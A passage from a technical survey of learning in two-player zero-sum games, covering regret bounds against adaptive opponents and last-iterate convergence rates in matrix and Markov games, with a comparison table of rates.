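against any opponent, including one that sees the learner's policy before choosing its own for the episode. S here counts the states of all steps together. With S states at each of H steps, the bound becomes H^(5/2)S√(AK), and the average regret falls to ε after about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes. If a best-responding opponent were available, that many episodes would also be enough to train a max-player policy with a shortfall of ε.

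The algorithm avoids the lag by keeping a large collection of candidate tables, each of which predicts the remaining loss in every state after the first step. For each table, it learns action probabilities as if the predictions were correct. It also keeps one set of weights over the tables and updates them using feedback from whole episodes.

Before each episode, the learner decides how much to rely on each table in each state. Following the table with the lowest prediction in every state would prevent the feedback from understating the loss of the policy in use, whatever the opponent does. But that table may have almost no weight, and the learner would then divide its feedback by a tiny number, making the estimates very noisy. The algorithm balances these two errors by solving an optimization problem that assumes the worst possible transitions.

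The method is impractical because it uses too many tables, about 6 × 10⁵⁰ in a game with 5 steps, 2 states per step and a million episodes. Liu, Luo and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same rate. Running a single bandit algorithm over all deterministic policies also gives √K regret, but with a factor exponential in HS. That factor is polynomial in the new bound, although the method's computation is exponential.

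The lower bound is of order H√(SAK) in the paper's notation. The upper bound matches its dependence on K and A up to logarithmic factors but is larger by a factor of √(HS).

An earlier √K result by Appel and Kosoy (2025) uses a lower benchmark, the value of a game in which the min-player sees the max-player's action before choosing its own. In matching pennies, that value is 0 per round instead of 1/2, so a learner could meet the benchmark without winning any rounds.

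### Two learners whose current policies must converge

Sometimes two learners train separately, and neither controls or observes the other. V-learning allows this, but its guarantee covers a policy assembled afterward from the training record. Last-iterate convergence is a stronger requirement that the policies used during training approach an equilibrium. It matters if the players need to play well while they learn, or if they use neural networks, which are hard to average.

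Requiring the players' current strategies, not just their averages, to approach equilibrium raises the number of rounds needed even in matrix games. When each player sees only its own payoffs, average strategies can approach equilibrium at a rate of t^(−1/2) after t rounds. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that current strategies can't in general do better than t^(−1/4) under a measure of error that penalizes large deviations. For the expected gap, the corresponding limit is t^(−1/3).

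A player close to equilibrium gives its opponent little to learn from. In matching pennies, if one player shows heads with probability 1/2 + δ, the other's two actions differ in expected payoff by only 2δ. Detecting that difference takes on the order of 1/δ² rounds, so the second player learns more slowly as the first approaches an even mix. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that the current strategies of certain algorithms with optimal √T regret do not converge.

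In matrix games, a learner that sees the opponent's actions avoids the penalty. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose current strategies converge at a rate of t^(−1/2) with high probability.

For Markov games, the best result with hidden actions dates from October 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, studies discounted games in which play continues along one path without restarting. With high probability, the Nash gap of the current policies at every round t is at most

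Õ( (A + B)(L + 1)^(1/4) / ((1 − γ)^(9/4) (t + 1)^(1/4)) )

from the worst starting state. The table compares this with earlier results, leaving out logarithms and the size of the game. ν is any fixed positive number.

| Game | Policies covered | Gap after t rounds | Rounds for a gap of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | Averages | t^(−1/2) | 1/ε² |
| Matrix game | Current, every round | t^(−1/4) | 1/ε⁴ |
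| Markov game, 2021 and 2024 | Final only | t^(−1/8) | 1/ε⁸ |
| Markov game, 2023 | Current, every round | t^(−1/(9+ν)) | 1/ε^(9+ν) |
| Markov game, October 2026 | Current, every round | t^(−1/4) | 1/ε⁴ |

The 2023 row is the result of Cai and colleagues. Halving ε multiplies the number of rounds by more than 500 under their bound and by 16 under Zhang's. A matrix game is a Markov game with one state, so the matrix-game limit also applies to Markov games, and the dependence on t in Zhang's bound is the best possible up to logarithms.

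L is an assumed upper bound on the expected time to get from any state to any other, and it must hold under every pair of stationary policies (policies that depend only on the state). If the earlier two-step game restarted forever, it would violate this strong reachability assumption, because players who always match at the start never reach y. The assumption excludes any game in which one player can keep the other away from part of the state space, so the learners never have to seek out rarely visited states. L is at least S − 1, since some state must come up at most once in S rounds on average.

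The bound is still very large, at about 10²¹ rounds (ignoring constants and logarithms) when γ = 0.9, each player has 10 actions, L = 1,000 and ε = 0.1.

Each player in Zhang's algorithm learns a matrix game in every state. The game's payoffs include estimates of later values, so the game changes whenever the estimates do. Cai and colleagues used one estimate both to average out noise and to define these payoffs. Zhang uses two estimates. The first follows the observed rewards and next states quickly. The second defines the payoffs and moves toward the first in small, capped steps, and only after play has visited every state since the last change. A penalty on small action probabilities keeps the policies stable, and it fades more slowly while the two estimates disagree.

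The algorithm also works against an opponent that uses another method, as long as the opponent's policy converges. Under the same reachability assumption, the learner's value approaches that of a best response, though Zhang proves no rate. This is consistent with the parity result because the opponent's limiting policy has no memory, so in the limit the learner faces an ordinary Markov decision process.
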